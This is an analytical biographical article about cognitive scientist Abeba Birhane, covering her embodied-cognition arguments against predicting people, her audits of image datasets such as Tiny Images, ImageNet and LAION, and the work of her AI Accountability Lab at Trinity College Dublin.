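# Abeba Birhane: from embodied cognitive science to Trinity's AI Accountability Lab

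## Education and the embodied view of the mind

Abeba Birhane is an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist who became known for auditing the image and text datasets used to train AI systems. She founded and leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, a research group that works to hold AI developers accountable for the effects of their systems.

| Date | Post or milestone |
|---|---|
| By April 2017 | Doctoral student in cognitive science, University College Dublin (UCD) |
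| October–December 2021 | Completes and defends her doctoral thesis |
| 2023 | Senior advisor in AI accountability, Mozilla Foundation; adjunct assistant professor, Trinity College Dublin |
| October 2023 | Member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI |
| November 2024 | Launches the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity |

Trinity College Dublin's *Professor Abeba Birhane named to TIME's inaugural TIME100 AI list* lists two posts Birhane held in 2023, one in computer science and one in public advocacy. Her training began outside both fields.

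### From physics to cognitive science

Birhane first studied physics in Ethiopia. She recalled in The Irish Times' *Getting to the heart of machine learning and complex humans* that when she came to Ireland, converting her qualification would have taken so much paperwork and so many exams that she decided to start from scratch with psychology and philosophy.

Published profiles disagree about where she took those first degrees, and some list both as from Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia. The Mary Mulvihill Award (2018), an Irish science-media prize for students, published a biography while she was still a doctoral student. It lists a BA in philosophy and a BSc in psychology from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. This version is better supported and fits her own account of starting again.

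Birhane then did a master's in cognitive science at UCD. The course combined neuroscience, philosophy, anthropology and computer science, and its students built computational models of mental faculties, so she had made such models before she began to criticise them. She stayed at UCD for her doctorate. An early departmental page, University College Dublin's *Abeba Birhane*, names the cognitive scientist Fred Cummins as her supervisor and gives the working title "Personhood and technology: Towards a Relational Ethics". She finished in the School of Computer Science under Anthony Ventresque. According to Research Ireland's *Global influence in the mission for accountability in AI*, she did the doctorate with Lero, the national research centre for software.

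The resulting thesis, Birhane's *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), combines this theoretical work with audits of image datasets and a study of the values in machine-learning research. Its title page is dated October 2021, and a University College Dublin profile from February 2022, *Anything that can be used against you will be used against you*, dates the defence to December 2021. Later biographies often give 2022, probably because the university's repository lists that year for *Automating Ambiguity* (2022).

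In 2018, as her work turned towards data, Birhane wrote an essay with Siobhán Grayson, a doctoral student in computer science at UCD. They argued that data scientists' values and interests shape what data science presents as truth. They were runners-up for the Mary Mulvihill Award.

### The mind as a computer and the mind in a body

Much of cognitive science developed around a comparison between the mind and a computer. On this view, the senses provide input, the brain stores and transforms symbols that represent things in the world, and behaviour is the output. The body takes in information and carries out actions, but a psychologist could in principle describe thinking without mentioning the body.

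Embodied cognitive scientists hold that what a creature perceives and thinks depends on its particular living body and on what that body can do in its surroundings. Birhane gives the example of a park bench, which is a different thing to a skateboarder, a homeless person and a casual visitor because each could do something different with it.

Proponents of enactive cognition also trace meaning to precariousness, their term for the fact that a living body has to keep itself going and can fail. Food, danger and company matter to an organism because its survival depends on them. In people, much of this meaning arises between individuals. For example, two speakers adjust to each other as they talk, and their conversation takes a course that neither planned.

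Birhane criticizes researchers for forgetting that describing the brain as a computer is only a comparison. People have long described the brain in terms of whatever technology impressed them most. The seventeenth-century anatomist Nicolas Steno wrote of cavities through which animal spirits flow, and later writers compared the brain to a galvanic battery and then to telegraph wires. She argues that when people think of themselves as machines, they can easily start to see machines as human.

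Birhane anticipates the objection that it is mere prejudice to deny silicon-based systems what we grant carbon-based ones. She replies that embodiment means more than having a physical body, since a living body continually makes and maintains the boundary between itself and its environment. This explains the distinction well enough, but not why a system would need such a boundary to understand a sentence. Her later work on language models has the same gap.

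Birhane (2017) had already presented the social half of this view to general readers in *Descartes was wrong*, an essay for the magazine *Aeon*. René Descartes looked for something he could not doubt and found only his own thinking. He could doubt that other people existed, so he left them out of his account of the self. Birhane contrasts this account with Ubuntu philosophy and the work of the Russian philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin. In Ubuntu philosophy, which originated in Africa, a newborn is not yet a person and acquires selfhood through interacting with others. Bakhtin held that people need another's point of view to see themselves as a whole.

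Birhane objects mostly to the laboratory habits that psychology inherited from Descartes. Psychologists test memory by taking people out of their daily lives and showing them flashcards, as if remembering happened entirely inside the skull. In the 1960s John Darley and Bibb Latané staged emergencies to find out why witnesses had failed to help Kitty Genovese, a woman murdered in New York. They concluded that people feel less responsible for helping when more bystanders are present. The psychologist Frances Cherry objected that counting bystanders leaves out the social setting, in which people did not take violence against women seriously and hesitated to step into what might be a domestic dispute.

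One of the essay's cases is solitary confinement, which its designers meant to reform prisoners by turning their thoughts inward. Studies find that after long enough in isolation, prisoners' sense of self breaks down. This is good evidence that a self needs company to stay intact, but a moderate follower of Descartes could accept that and still deny the stronger thesis that a self consists of relationships.

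### The argument against predicting people

In the 2021 *Artificial Life* article *The Impossibility of Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane used this view of the person to argue against software that classifies people and predicts their behavior. The article is also the third chapter of the thesis, and its argument has five steps.

The argument begins with the claim that people are complex adaptive systems. A person's behavior depends on a history that nobody else shares and on interactions in which small differences can grow large. Such systems also have no natural boundaries. Someone forecasting whether a teenager will finish school has to decide whether to count the family, the street and the school's budget as part of the system, and can never be certain of having included enough.

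Birhane follows the complexity theorist Paul Cilliers, who held that nobody can compress a complex system without losing some of its complexity. A complete model of a person would have to be as complex and unpredictable as the person. Every usable model therefore leaves something out, and what it leaves out depends on the modeller's purpose. In an example Birhane borrows, a portrait can serve as a model of a human being for someone who wants to remember a friend, a shop mannequin for someone who wants to buy clothes, and a pig for someone who wants to study biology.

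Software then fixes the modeller's choices in place. A hiring program relies on a definition of a good employee, usually drawn from past hiring. Amazon trained such a tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and dropped it after discovering that it discriminated against women. In Birhane's view, such results are to be expected when a company treats the record of its own habits as the truth about applicants.

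The fourth step is that predictions help bring about what they predict. If software sends more police to a district, officers will record more crime there, and the new records will seem to confirm the forecast. Birhane draws on Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who call forecasts that influence their own targets "performative". But their examples also include forecasts that can prevent what they predict, such as a crime forecast that sends police to a place where their presence may deter the crime. Her heading for the discussion, "a self-fulfilling prophecy", therefore describes only some systems, and each system has to be studied to find out whether it applies.

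The harm falls unequally, and the companies that choose the categories bear little of it. Models trained on past data reproduce its prejudices, so they again harm the people those prejudices have already hurt. These people also rarely know that a program has scored them, or why, which makes the score hard to contest.

Birhane likes to contrast Shazam, an app that names a song from a short recording, with software that predicts who will be a good hire. Shazam works very well, she told The Irish Times, because it searches a database for one narrow pattern. The right answer already exists, anyone can check it, and naming the song does not change it. Whether an applicant will be a good colleague in three years is not recorded in any database. It depends partly on the manager, the team and the work they give her, and on what the employer means by "good". If the program rejects her, the employer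 never finds out whether it was wrong.

The second step is weak because the lack of a perfect model does not show that useful forecasts are impossible. Cilliers's argument also applies to the weather, and weather forecasts are plainly useful. Birhane concedes much of this. She says that she does not oppose all prediction, and that it may be possible to predict a person's "general dynamics" under certain conditions. She does hold that precisely predicting a specific person's behaviour is impossible in principle. But employers and courts seldom need precision. They need forecasts good enough to improve a decision, and whether they can get them is an empirical question.

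### Measured attempts to predict lives

Researchers usually score such forecasts with a statistic called R²:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors, added up) ÷ (the squared errors from guessing the average for everyone, added up)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the model did no better than guessing the average.

Birhane's own evidence was the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children at age 15 from data gathered between birth and age 9. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports best scores of around 0.2 for several outcomes. The winners did only modestly better than a regression using four variables picked by a domain expert.

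The main evidence on the other side comes from Denmark. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) treated a life as a text in which each hospital visit, job or change of income is a short sentence. Drawing on day-by-day records of about six million people, they trained a model of the type used for language, then used it to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would survive the next four years. The model scored 0.41 on a correlation measure where 1 is perfect, 11 per cent better than the alternatives they tried, and they concluded that accurate individual prediction is possible. I think this is a real improvement on a hard task, but a score of 0.41 still leaves many individual errors, and death is a much better-defined outcome than being a good hire.

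In the broadest and most recent test so far, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the survey behind the Fragile Families Challenge to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, with R² reaching 0.62 for a teenager's height and 0.53 for household income. But the elaborate procedure added little over a regression on a single variable. Its median advantage was 0.01 across all outcomes and only 0.06 among the most predictable tenth.

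Cantrell and colleagues describe the limits of these figures. They used data on about 2,100 families and standard methods, and did not test newer ones such as models pre-trained on many other data tables. They predicted outcomes six years ahead, while many social services look weeks or months ahead. On the other hand, they trained and tested on the same cohort, so their models did not have to cope with changes in society as real systems do. They also cite a 2026 study in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a far larger population register, largely because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. That finding could lend some support to Birhane's view.

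A model with a low R² can still make useful forecasts. Suppose one child in ten will be suspended from school, and a model picks out a fifth of the children, who have a 30 per cent risk, while the rest have a 5 per cent risk. Its R² is only about 0.11, yet a school with too few tutors would do much better using the model to decide which children to tutor than choosing at random. But if the school treated every child on the list as a future troublemaker, it would be wrong about seven in ten of them.

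So the measurements support Birhane's practical warning, at least for decisions that single out individuals. Most of the 484 outcomes scored well below even that invented model. The measurements cannot establish her claim about impossibility in principle, because better data might raise the scores. Her moral argument does not depend on the scores, because a forecast that brings about its own outcome will look accurate, and a firm that has always underpaid some group can predict that group's low pay very well.

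### Language models and linguistic agency

In *Large Models of What?* (2024), Birhane and Marek McGann, a psychologist at Mary Immaculate College in Limerick, accept that language models succeed as engineering. They deny that this success amounts to linguistic agency, the capacity to act through language as people do. They trace exaggerated claims about the models to the assumptions that a language is a distinct and complete thing whose essential features a model can capture, and that data can hold all of it.

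They describe language instead as something people do together, and name three features of that activity that models lack: embodiment, participation and precariousness. Their main example is "algospeak", the altered vocabulary people use to get past automated moderation online, such as "unalive" for "kill". The speakers have something to lose if the software catches them, and they keep changing the words as it starts to detect the old ones.

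Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, thinks Birhane and McGann's article is wrong in interesting ways. In a short commentary, *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, he objects that he knows nobody who would call these models complete in either sense. The objection has force, because a developer can claim that a model uses English well without claiming that it contains all of English. Birhane and McGann could answer that people rely on assumptions they would never state, but they would then have to show which claims fail without those assumptions.

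The AI progress of 2025 and 2026 bears on the part of their case that concerns behaviour anyone can check, such as how models deal with clarification, jokes, newly coined words and the thread of a conversation. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, including systematic generalisation, multi-step reasoning and learning from material in the prompt. A model that correctly uses an invented word from its prompt disproves any claim that it can't handle new words. Arguments based on what models cannot do have held up poorly, and the thesis's unqualified statement that AI systems do not understand now needs to specify a sense of "understand".

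The core enactive argument still stands because it never depended on performance. The same article notes that models still lack embodiment, persistent learning while in use, and the stable internal state that human-like understanding would require. Solving harder problems does not give them any of these. But a criterion that no performance could satisfy also predicts very little about performance. A user who knows that a model is not a linguistic agent still can't tell whether to trust its translation. The distinction matters more for responsibility, because a program that writes "I promise" loses nothing by breaking the promise, so someone else has to be accountable for it.

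### Relational ethics

Birhane developed a constructive proposal alongside the criticism. In *Algorithmic Injustices*, a short paper that won a workshop prize, Birhane and Cummins (2019) objected that most remedies for biased software were technical and did not start from the people the software hurt. They called technical fixes necessary but warned that such fixes can hide bias without removing it. Birhane develops the idea in the seventh chapter of the thesis, drawing on enactive cognition, complexity science and Black feminist thought about knowledge.

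Developers of hiring software usually begin with past data and a target for accuracy, and someone checks later whether error rates differ between groups. Birhane and Cummins would have them begin with the applicants whom such systems most often fail, and judge any solution by what it does for those applicants, even if another design would suit the majority better. Before predicting who will succeed, the team would ask why some people succeeded at the company in the past. If managers promoted people like themselves, the pattern is evidence about the managers, and the team should not use it to model applicants.

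The developer would also treat the software as something that alters working life, since applicants will adapt themselves to its criteria. Because what a society counts as fair changes, the team would have to keep its definition of fairness open to revision after release.

*Five views on the foundations of data science*, an article on the field's assumptions, also draws on Birhane's work to argue that correcting a bias, ignoring it and modelling the pattern in the data are all choices that reflect values, and that data scientists should not make them alone. One possible outcome is that nobody builds the system. Birhane told University College Dublin that relational ethics means questioning the model itself, for example by asking whether a model can really predict emotion.

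Birhane and Cummins explain where to start much more clearly than how to finish. They give no rule for cases in which the affected groups disagree, and a definition of fairness that stays open is difficult for a regulator to enforce. Putting understanding before prediction can also have drawbacks, since a hospital that can forecast which patients will deteriorate tonight has good reason to act on the forecast before anyone can explain it.

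## From theory to dataset audits: the doctoral and Mozilla years

Birhane's interest moved away from cognitive science about halfway through her doctorate. She told the MacArthur Foundation, an American funder that later supported her laboratory, that she had become much more interested in investigating AI systems "that have real consequences on actual people". She also found this work more rewarding because it could make an immediate difference to marginalised communities. Dataset audits gave her evidence that sceptics could check by looking at the files. These audits systematically examine what a training dataset contains, how its makers gathered and labelled it, and what harm it may do. Her argument against predicting people had depended instead on a theory of what people are, which a critic could simply reject.

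### 80 Million Tiny Images

Birhane did her first large audit with Vinay Prabhu, a machine-learning researcher then at the Californian company UnifyID. They examined two collections of photographs that researchers used to train and test image-recognition programs. One was 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures that three computer scientists at MIT and New York University had assembled in 2006.

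The labels came from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. In *Tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman describe how they took its non-abstract nouns, collected pictures through internet search engines, and loosely labelled each picture with one of the nouns. WordNet contains slurs, as a record of English should, but when a slur is used as an image label, a program can learn to apply it to people.

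Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, listed all 75,846 labels in 80 Million Tiny Images with the number of images under each, and picked out offensive ones. One racial slur had nearly 2,000 images, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels* reports that nine derogatory terms each had more than a thousand images. The pictures often had nothing to do with the label. The Register found that one picture labelled "whore" showed a mother holding her baby beside Santa Claus.

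The Register, a technology news site, alerted MIT to the findings in the summer of 2020. Antonio Torralba, one of the makers, apologised and said they should have screened the images and labels by hand. He first said the dataset was offline so the lab could remove the offending material. The makers then withdrew it permanently and asked other researchers to delete their copies. In a statement reprinted by The Next Web (2020), they explained that the images were too many and too small for people to inspect reliably.

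That explains why they could not check the pictures, but a few people could have read the list of labels. The makers of ImageNet, the other dataset in the audit, had already reviewed their 2,832 categories of people, judged 1,593 potentially offensive and planned to remove them. Prabhu and Birhane had recommended the same for Tiny Images. Removing offensive categories would have left some offensive pictures under innocent labels, but it would have kept the dataset open to further correction.

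Birhane had misgivings about the withdrawal of Tiny Images. She writes in her thesis that looking after a dataset takes continued effort from its makers and users, and that retiring one raises its own questions. She cites a study of Tiny Images and two other withdrawn datasets. Those two remained widely available through file-sharing sites and in derived datasets, and researchers were still using them in published papers months later.

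*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) uses the case to argue that even a small number of bad samples can cancel the advantage of so much data. This goes too far, since deleting a few hundred labels would have left most of the collection intact. The more serious problem was that researchers had used the dataset for 14 years, in hundreds of published studies, before anyone audited it.

### ImageNet

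ImageNet also takes its categories from WordNet, but paid workers checked its labels. It holds more than 14 million images. Prabhu and Birhane audited the subset that researchers used most, about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes.

They could not look at every picture, so they used software to narrow the search. A face-analysis program found 101,070 people in 83,436 images, and the dataset's makers had not obtained consent from any of these people. Birhane's thesis gives the prevalence as 7.6 per cent, which is the number of people divided by the total number of images in the dataset, but only about 6 per cent of the images show a person.

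A second program scored each image for sexual content, and the auditors averaged the scores within each class. Five classes stood out, all clothing worn mostly by young women: bikinis, two kinds of swimsuit, miniskirts and bras. Five volunteers labelled the roughly 7,000 images in these classes by hand. They agreed unanimously that 61 were pornographic, exposed someone's genitals, or showed women photographed secretly on a beach or up the skirt. The bikini class contained 24 of the beach pictures.

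Sixty-one images are less than 0.005 per cent of the subset. The true number is probably higher, because the auditors concentrated on a few classes and discarded every image on which the volunteers disagreed. Even a low rate is little comfort to the women pictured. The auditors used a commercial face search engine to identify some of them, including teachers, medical professionals and professors. They alerted ImageNet's makers and withheld further details to avoid leading others to the images.

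The audit also showed the limits of searching by machine. One image of exposed genitals, in the kimono class, was an art photograph by Nobuyoshi Araki, though possessing it would still be a crime in some countries. The auditors used programs that guess gender from appearance, a practice they call scientifically flawed, so their hand-labelled list is better evidence than their gender statistics.

Prabhu and Birhane recommended blurring faces, having ethics boards review data collection, and publishing an "audit card" listing each dataset's known faults. They also suggested replacing some images with photographs of people who had consented and been paid, but cautioned that only rich institutions might be able to afford such datasets and that the people in them might be mostly poor.

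ImageNet's makers later blurred the faces in its images, and another group built PASS, a dataset without people. Birhane says the audit inspired both.

### What machine-learning papers value

To help explain why so many researchers had used these datasets without examining them, Birhane and five co-authors studied what the field praises. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022) combines close reading with counting to analyze 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019.

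For each paper, the annotators recorded how the researchers justified the project, whether they discussed possible harm, and who employed and funded them. They also marked passages that presented a quality, such as speed or novelty, as desirable, and built their list of values from these. The thesis version has 67 values. Performance came first, followed by building on past work, generalisation (working well on new data) and efficiency. According to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), performance appeared as a value in 87 per cent of the papers.

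Only 15 per cent of the papers connected their project to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible harm. The share with authors from large technology companies rose from 13 per cent in the earlier two years to 47 per cent in the later two.

Researchers who have built a faster algorithm naturally write mostly about its speed, and their silence about harm does not prove that they are indifferent to it. A paper on the mathematics of optimisation may not be written with any particular use in mind. Still, these were among the field's most influential papers, so they helped set the standard by which others judged their own work. *Metaethical Perspectives* describes a feedback loop in which an emphasis on performance leads later researchers to pursue performance further.

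The figure for harm describes the period before 2020, when NeurIPS began to ask authors for a statement on their work's broader impact, so it is a poor guide to current practice. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to other parts of computer science, but it covers only abstracts, where authors have little room to discuss harm. The researchers plan to study introductions and full papers next.

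### Automatic photo cropping

Birhane and Prabhu next turned to everyday software. Twitter automatically cropped photographs around the spot where a program predicted viewers would look. In September 2020 users posted tests in which the program seemed to prefer white faces, including one where it repeatedly chose the American senator Mitch McConnell. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) recounts that users also found crops centred on men's heads but on women's chests.

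Prabhu, Birhane and John Whaley tested the cropping systems of Twitter, Apple and Google in *Auditing Saliency Cropping Algorithms* (2022). In one experiment they put faces of people of different races and genders into a single tall image and recorded which face remained after cropping. In another they used full-length photographs of women in front of logo-covered backdrops like those at film premieres. They found racial and gender biases in all three systems, but only Twitter's system frequently cropped the women in a way that resembled a "male gaze", focusing on the body and not the face.

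A study by Twitter's researchers, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), had found little sign of this. They took 100 photographs of each gender, chosen because the program might crop to something other than the head, and at most three crops per gender missed the head. They suggested that in those cases the program had centered the crop on text, such as the number on a sports jersey.

The two results are compatible. If the program tends to crop around lettering, photographs full of logos will produce many more bad crops than an ordinary sample. The program may then have had no particular tendency to crop around women's bodies, although it still cut off some women's heads.

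Twitter had already removed the program in May 2021, largely because of the publicity around the users' tests, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023). The formal audit is therefore more useful for understanding why the crops went wrong than why Twitter abandoned them.

### Mozilla and the adjunct posts

In 2022 Birhane became a senior fellow in trustworthy AI at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. She moved from the fellowship to a role as senior adviser on AI accountability in 2023. Alongside this work she held adjunct posts, first at University College Dublin and then at Trinity, her listed affiliation on papers from June 2023.

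Wikipedia also lists DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as one of her workplaces. Her thesis lists a paper on public participation in AI that she wrote with several co-authors, including William Isaac, Iason Gabriel and Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind. But co-authorship does not establish that she was employed there, and her role and dates remain unconfirmed.

### Hateful text in LAION

During the fellowship, Birhane returned to datasets, which had grown far larger. LAION is a family of very large public datasets of images and text from the web, used to train models that generate or recognise images. The text paired with each image is usually its "alt text", the web page's description of the image. Many developers assumed that the quantity of data would make up for bad examples.

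Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, tested this assumption by comparing LAION-400M, with 400 million pairs, and LAION-2B-en, with 2.32 billion. They drew 100,000 random descriptions from each of the files that make up the two datasets, 3.2 million from the smaller and 12.8 million from the larger. A program called Pysentimiento then estimated the probability that each description was hateful, aggressive or targeted at someone. They counted a description if any of the three probabilities exceeded 0.5:

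Hate content rate = 100 × (descriptions counted) ÷ (descriptions sampled)

The rate was 0.298 per cent in the smaller dataset and 0.344 per cent in the larger, or 46 more descriptions in every 100,000. The reported increase of "nearly 12%" is cautious because it compares the top of the smaller dataset's margin of error with the bottom of the larger one's. The central estimates give an increase of about 15 per cent. Both percentages are relative to a very low starting rate. The Mozilla Foundation's *As AI companies scale LLM datasets, they scale hate too* reports a "significantly higher rate — nearly 12%", which a hurried reader could take to mean that 12 per cent of the dataset is hateful.

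The sample was so large that chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and the larger dataset had the higher rate whatever cut-off they chose. But the filtering had changed as well as the size. LAION's makers used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image and a text match, to discard pairs scoring below 0.3 for the smaller dataset, but only those below 0.28 for the larger. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that this looser filter may explain part of the increase. The comparison shows that this expansion brought in a higher proportion of such text, but it doesn't show that expanding a dataset always does so.

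An automatic classifier can apply one consistent rule to millions of captions, which no team of people could do, but it is much less reliable about any single caption. In the paper's examples, captions for violent pornography score above 0.9, but a joke begging a man to burn his trousers also scores above the cut-off for aggressive text. The classifier processes only the captions, so it misses a degrading picture with a bland caption. The paper also cites evidence that hate-speech classifiers are more likely to mark tweets in African-American English as abusive.

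The comparison still holds if the program makes the same mistakes at the same rate in both datasets, but it could mislead if the larger dataset contains more of the kind of text that the program misreads. People would have to check a sample from each dataset to find out. The researchers encouraged others to repeat the work with different classifiers. *Into the LAION's Den*, a later version by Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, appeared at NeurIPS with the same main finding.

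### Racial classification and the size of the dataset

The 2023 paper also tested models trained on the two datasets. Birhane and her colleagues used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had consented, been paid and stated their own race and gender. All wore the same grey T-shirt and had a neutral expression. For each face, a CLIP-type model chose the best match among "human being", four animal labels, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". OpenAI had used the last seven labels in its own test for bias.

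When the training data grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, the largest model design they tested matched 9 per cent of faces to "human being", down from 19 per cent, and 77 per cent of Black men to "criminal", up from 14 per cent. Accuracy on a standard image-recognition test improved slightly, so a developer who checked only that score would have thought the model had got better.

A follow-up, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), examined 14 models and showed that this result depended on the model. The smaller models matched fewer people to "criminal" after training on more data. The table gives the percentage of men in each group whom the models matched to "criminal", first with 400 million training pairs and then with 2 billion.

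| Model | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (150 million parameters) | 89 → 49 | 84 → 38 | 63 → 27 | 42 → 10 |
| ViT-B-32 (151 million) | 99 → 80 | 98 → 51 | 89 → 33 | 89 → 10 |
| ViT-L-14 (428 million) | 12 → 77 | 2 → 71 | 8 → 61 | 0 → 29 |

The large model's increases for Black and Latino men, 65 and 69 percentage points, became the headline. Only one of the three designs in the table supports the claim in Mozilla Foundation's *Scaling generative AI datasets disproportionately scales racist outputs* (2024) that larger datasets make a model more likely to classify people of colour as criminals. The racial gap was more consistent. All three models trained on 2 billion pairs classified Black men as criminals most often and Asian men least often, even where the overall rate had fallen.

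The large model was already biased against these men before the expansion. For Black men, "criminal" gained 63 points in the paper's breakdown while "suspicious person" lost 65, so one derogatory label mostly replaced another. White women fared worse by a different measure, as their share of "human being" matches fell by 56 points.

Birhane and colleagues admit that different labels or wording could easily reverse the results. Seven of the eight labels were insulting, and the options did not include "a man in a grey T-shirt", which a model might have scored higher. The test shows which insults a model associates with which faces, but it does not measure how often a finished product would apply insulting labels to people. It is still a fair warning to developers who use such models to sort pictures of people, especially since the researchers took their procedure from OpenAI's test and the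 models' published example code.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examines the link between data and model more directly. The researchers cropped individual people out of the dataset's images and had three models label their apparent race or ethnicity, instructing them to do so only where the visual cues were clear. This let the researchers compare how the dataset portrays different groups with the biases of models trained on it.

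LAION took its datasets offline in December 2023, after researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported links to suspected child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, which includes LAION-2B-en. LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The clean-up dealt with illegal images, a different problem from the hateful descriptions Birhane had measured. Researchers have continued to audit the collection. Most recently, *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) examined it for age, gender, race and emotion biases.

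## The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin

Birhane had carried out her earlier audits with co-authors assembled for each project. The AI Accountability Lab gave her a staff and a budget. It opened in Trinity's School of Computer Science and Statistics on the evening of 28 November 2024, according to Silicon Republic's *An expert group to keep AI accountable launched at Trinity* (2024). The lab is also part of ADAPT, a national research centre for digital technology, where Birhane was then a research fellow. She has since become an assistant professor of AI in the same school, though her Trinity staff page gives no start date for the post.

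### Funding, staff and aims

The lab began with just under €1.5 million in philanthropic funding from the AI Collaborative, Luminate and the MacArthur Foundation. The first two belong to the Omidyar Group, a network of organisations set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. Trinity announced the total without a breakdown, but the MacArthur Foundation puts its contribution since 2024 at $400,000, roughly a quarter of the total if all of it went towards the initial funding.

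In 2025 the European AI & Society Fund added about €200,000, which the AI Accountability Lab is using to develop an audit method that combines computational tests, theories of justice and existing regulation. The Bestseller Foundation also supports the lab, and the UK government's AI Security Institute paid for the lab's study of companion apps.

Harshvardhan Pandit, Dick Blankvoort, Maribeth Rauh, Riccardo Angius, Adel Shaaban and Syrine Enneifer listed the lab as their affiliation on papers in 2026. Anthony Ventresque, under whom Birhane finished her doctorate, now works in Trinity's Complex Software Lab and co-wrote the companion study.

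The lab uses "accountability" broadly. Its researchers study the AI field as a whole and how regulation is made, and they audit individual models, products and datasets. They trace some of the most stubborn problems to "extractive technological ecologies and oppressive capitalist structures". Birhane described a more practical aim to the MacArthur Foundation, which is that evaluators should be able to tell a vendor that its product is not up to standard and that the vendor is responsible for the harm it may cause.

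At the launch, Trinity used two examples from public services to show why such work was needed. The first was a liver-allocation algorithm in Britain's National Health Service under which patients younger than 45 seemed unable to get a transplant, however ill they were. The second was a risk-scoring tool for Danish child protection. The lab's main studies so far have dealt with industry and consumer products, which outsiders can examine without a hospital's or a ministry's permission.

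### Computer vision and surveillance

The MacArthur Foundation credits the lab with a study that predates it. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Birhane and four co-authors posted *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* in 2023, fourteen months before the lab launched. *Nature* published the final version in 2025 as "Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology". The researchers wanted to know how much research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, feeds into technology for watching people.

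Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* reports that the researchers analysed more than 19,000 papers from one long-running conference and more than 23,000 patents. The number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The researchers also read a random subset of 100 papers and patents by hand. According to Nature Asia, 90 per cent of those papers and 86 per cent of those patents extracted data about people.

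They read the papers by hand partly because a search for words such as "people" would miss many relevant ones. Computer-vision researchers call finding something in a picture "object detection", and the "object" is often a person. Myra Cheng, a co-author, told 404 Media in *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this usage makes it easier for researchers to ignore what their work does to people. The term could equally be a harmless technical convention, since the same program may detect cars, dogs and pedestrians.

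The 90 per cent figure is striking, even though the small sample gives it a margin of error of several points either way. But extracting data about people covers much more than surveillance in the ordinary sense. A car that brakes for a pedestrian has to detect a human body, and so does a program that measures a patient's gait. The claim in Scimex's headline that "Most computer-vision research is for spying on people" is therefore too strong. The fivefold rise also partly reflects the growth of the field, so the share of papers matters more than the number.

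Birhane said in Trinity's announcement that people generally assume only a small portion of computer-vision research is harmful. The study shows that analysing people is central to the field, at least at this conference. It doesn't establish what portion is harmful, because that depends on who uses the patents and for what. Jathan Sadowski, whose commentary *Nature* published alongside the paper, agreed with the researchers that the study reveals close ties between academic work and surveillance by armies, police forces and companies.

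Microsoft produced the most surveillance-linked work, followed by Carnegie Mellon University, whose researchers were among the collaborators. Ranking by volume favors large institutions. Birhane hoped activists would use the findings to demand change and suggested that computer-vision researchers refuse or cancel surveillance projects.

### Industry influence on regulation

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) turned to the rules meant to restrain such uses. Regulatory capture means that an industry bends rules or regulators towards its own interests. The researchers aimed to list all the ways AI companies might do this and count how often news reports describe them.

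Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports and earlier research on tobacco, oil and pharmaceutical companies, and identified 27 mechanisms. Some are familiar, such as lobbying and the "revolving door" through which officials move into industry jobs and back. Others concern argument and publicity, such as hyping a technology or playing down its risks.

The researchers then applied the list to 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that experts had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. Two people annotated each article separately, then met to settle their differences. They recorded 249 instances of the mechanisms, and found none in 11 of the Reuters articles. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation,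 appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape were the next most common.

Before their discussions, the two annotators had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles. They agreed on at least one mechanism for another 44 and on none for 35. Exact agreement is hard with 27 mechanisms to choose from, but the lack of any overlap in about a third of the articles suggests that another team could arrive at quite different totals. The discussions sharpened some definitions. For example, one annotator had labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government. The group then limited that label to explicit threats and dropped the annotation.

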